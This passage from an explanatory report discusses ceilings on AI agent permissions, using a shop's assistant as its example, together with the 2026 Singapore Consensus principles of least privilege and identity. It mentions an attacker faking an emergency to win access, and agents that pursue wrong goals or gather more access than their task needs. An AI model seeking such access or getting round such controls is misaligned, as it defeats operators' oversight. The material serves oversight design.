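Temporarily lifting a limit requires its own restrictions. The shop might let the assistant install fixes for two hours, and only those signed by the software's supplier. A person should grant this access only after confirming the emergency from a source the assistant can't write to. Otherwise an attacker could fake an emergency to get the shop to grant the access. Staff should also rehearse the procedure so they can see how the agent behaves with the new access before an emergency occurs.

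The four criteria leave out how capable the model is because they concern what happens if it does the wrong thing. Delay can hold back more work when the model is more capable, which is a good reason to review a limit that the operator may lift on evidence, but a poor reason to remove a ceiling. A change in the consequences is a better reason. For instance, if the shop starts keeping deleted records for 30 days, it can undo a wrong deletion, and the limit on deleting records could become one that the operator may lift on evidence.

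A ceiling also has to stay fixed as access grows. In Parisel's scheme, the owner of the security policy sets the threshold for dangerous influence between agents independently of the agents' current permissions, and adding a new action doesn't change it. Changing the threshold requires a separate decision, and Parisel recommends recording its value, the reason for it and the version of the catalogue behind it. There's no evidence yet of how well such thresholds last under commercial pressure. The shop could adopt the same rule for its ceilings and require the owner's signature for any change.

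### The Singapore Consensus

The 2026 Singapore Consensus, which grew out of a meeting that May, is the closest thing to an international statement on these limits. It has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff of AI companies and government institutes. Its main report sets research priorities. In a companion report on agents, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) set out ten principles, starting with least privilege.

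In their version of the principle, an agent's permissions change as its task does. An agent needs explicit authorisation for wider access and shouldn't simply inherit it from broad permissions assigned at deployment. The shop's assistant broke the principle whenever it could still issue refunds while answering a question about opening hours.

The principle addresses three groups:

- Agent developers should tie permissions to the current task, define which actions are out of scope, and build checks that reveal attempts to gain more access.
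- Deployers, the organisations that put agents to work, should set the points at which an out-of-scope action needs fresh authorisation. They should also make sure that agents don't have excessive access to the machines they run on.
- Cloud platforms should provide isolated environments with restricted files and network connections.

A second principle, on identity, supports reopening approvals after an upgrade. Under this principle, model developers should signal material changes, such as an increase in capability, and deployers should have the agent's credentials attested again when the underlying model changes. This is narrower than rechecking every permission, but a model change triggers both.

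The companion report also describes real limits that resemble ceilings. China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology recommends prohibiting agents from using administrator privileges, which would have ruled out the shop's grant in week 11. Under OpenAI's published practices, an agent should be unable to take some actions at all and should need a person's explicit authorisation each time for others.

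Bengio and colleagues want autonomy to be "earned rather than granted by default", with agents that have proved reliable needing fewer human approvals. This works for actions that people have watched the agent take many times, but applying it to new kinds of action would be a mistake, because a clean record under narrow access is little evidence of how the agent will handle them.

The Consensus isn't a policy document. Bengio and colleagues call the companion report's findings exploratory and note that least privilege is not yet an enforceable regulation. The companion report covers agents that are compromised, misused or malfunctioning, but not those that work as built and effectively pursue the wrong goals. It therefore offers little help with an agent whose skill has outgrown its trustworthiness, which is one of the main reasons for having ceilings.

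Bengio and colleagues also stress that no single party controls the whole system. The shop can set its own ceilings, but it rents its model and may not find out when the supplier replaces it. The shop should ask for a contract that fixes the model version, requires notice before any change, and lets the shop keep the old version long enough to test the new one.
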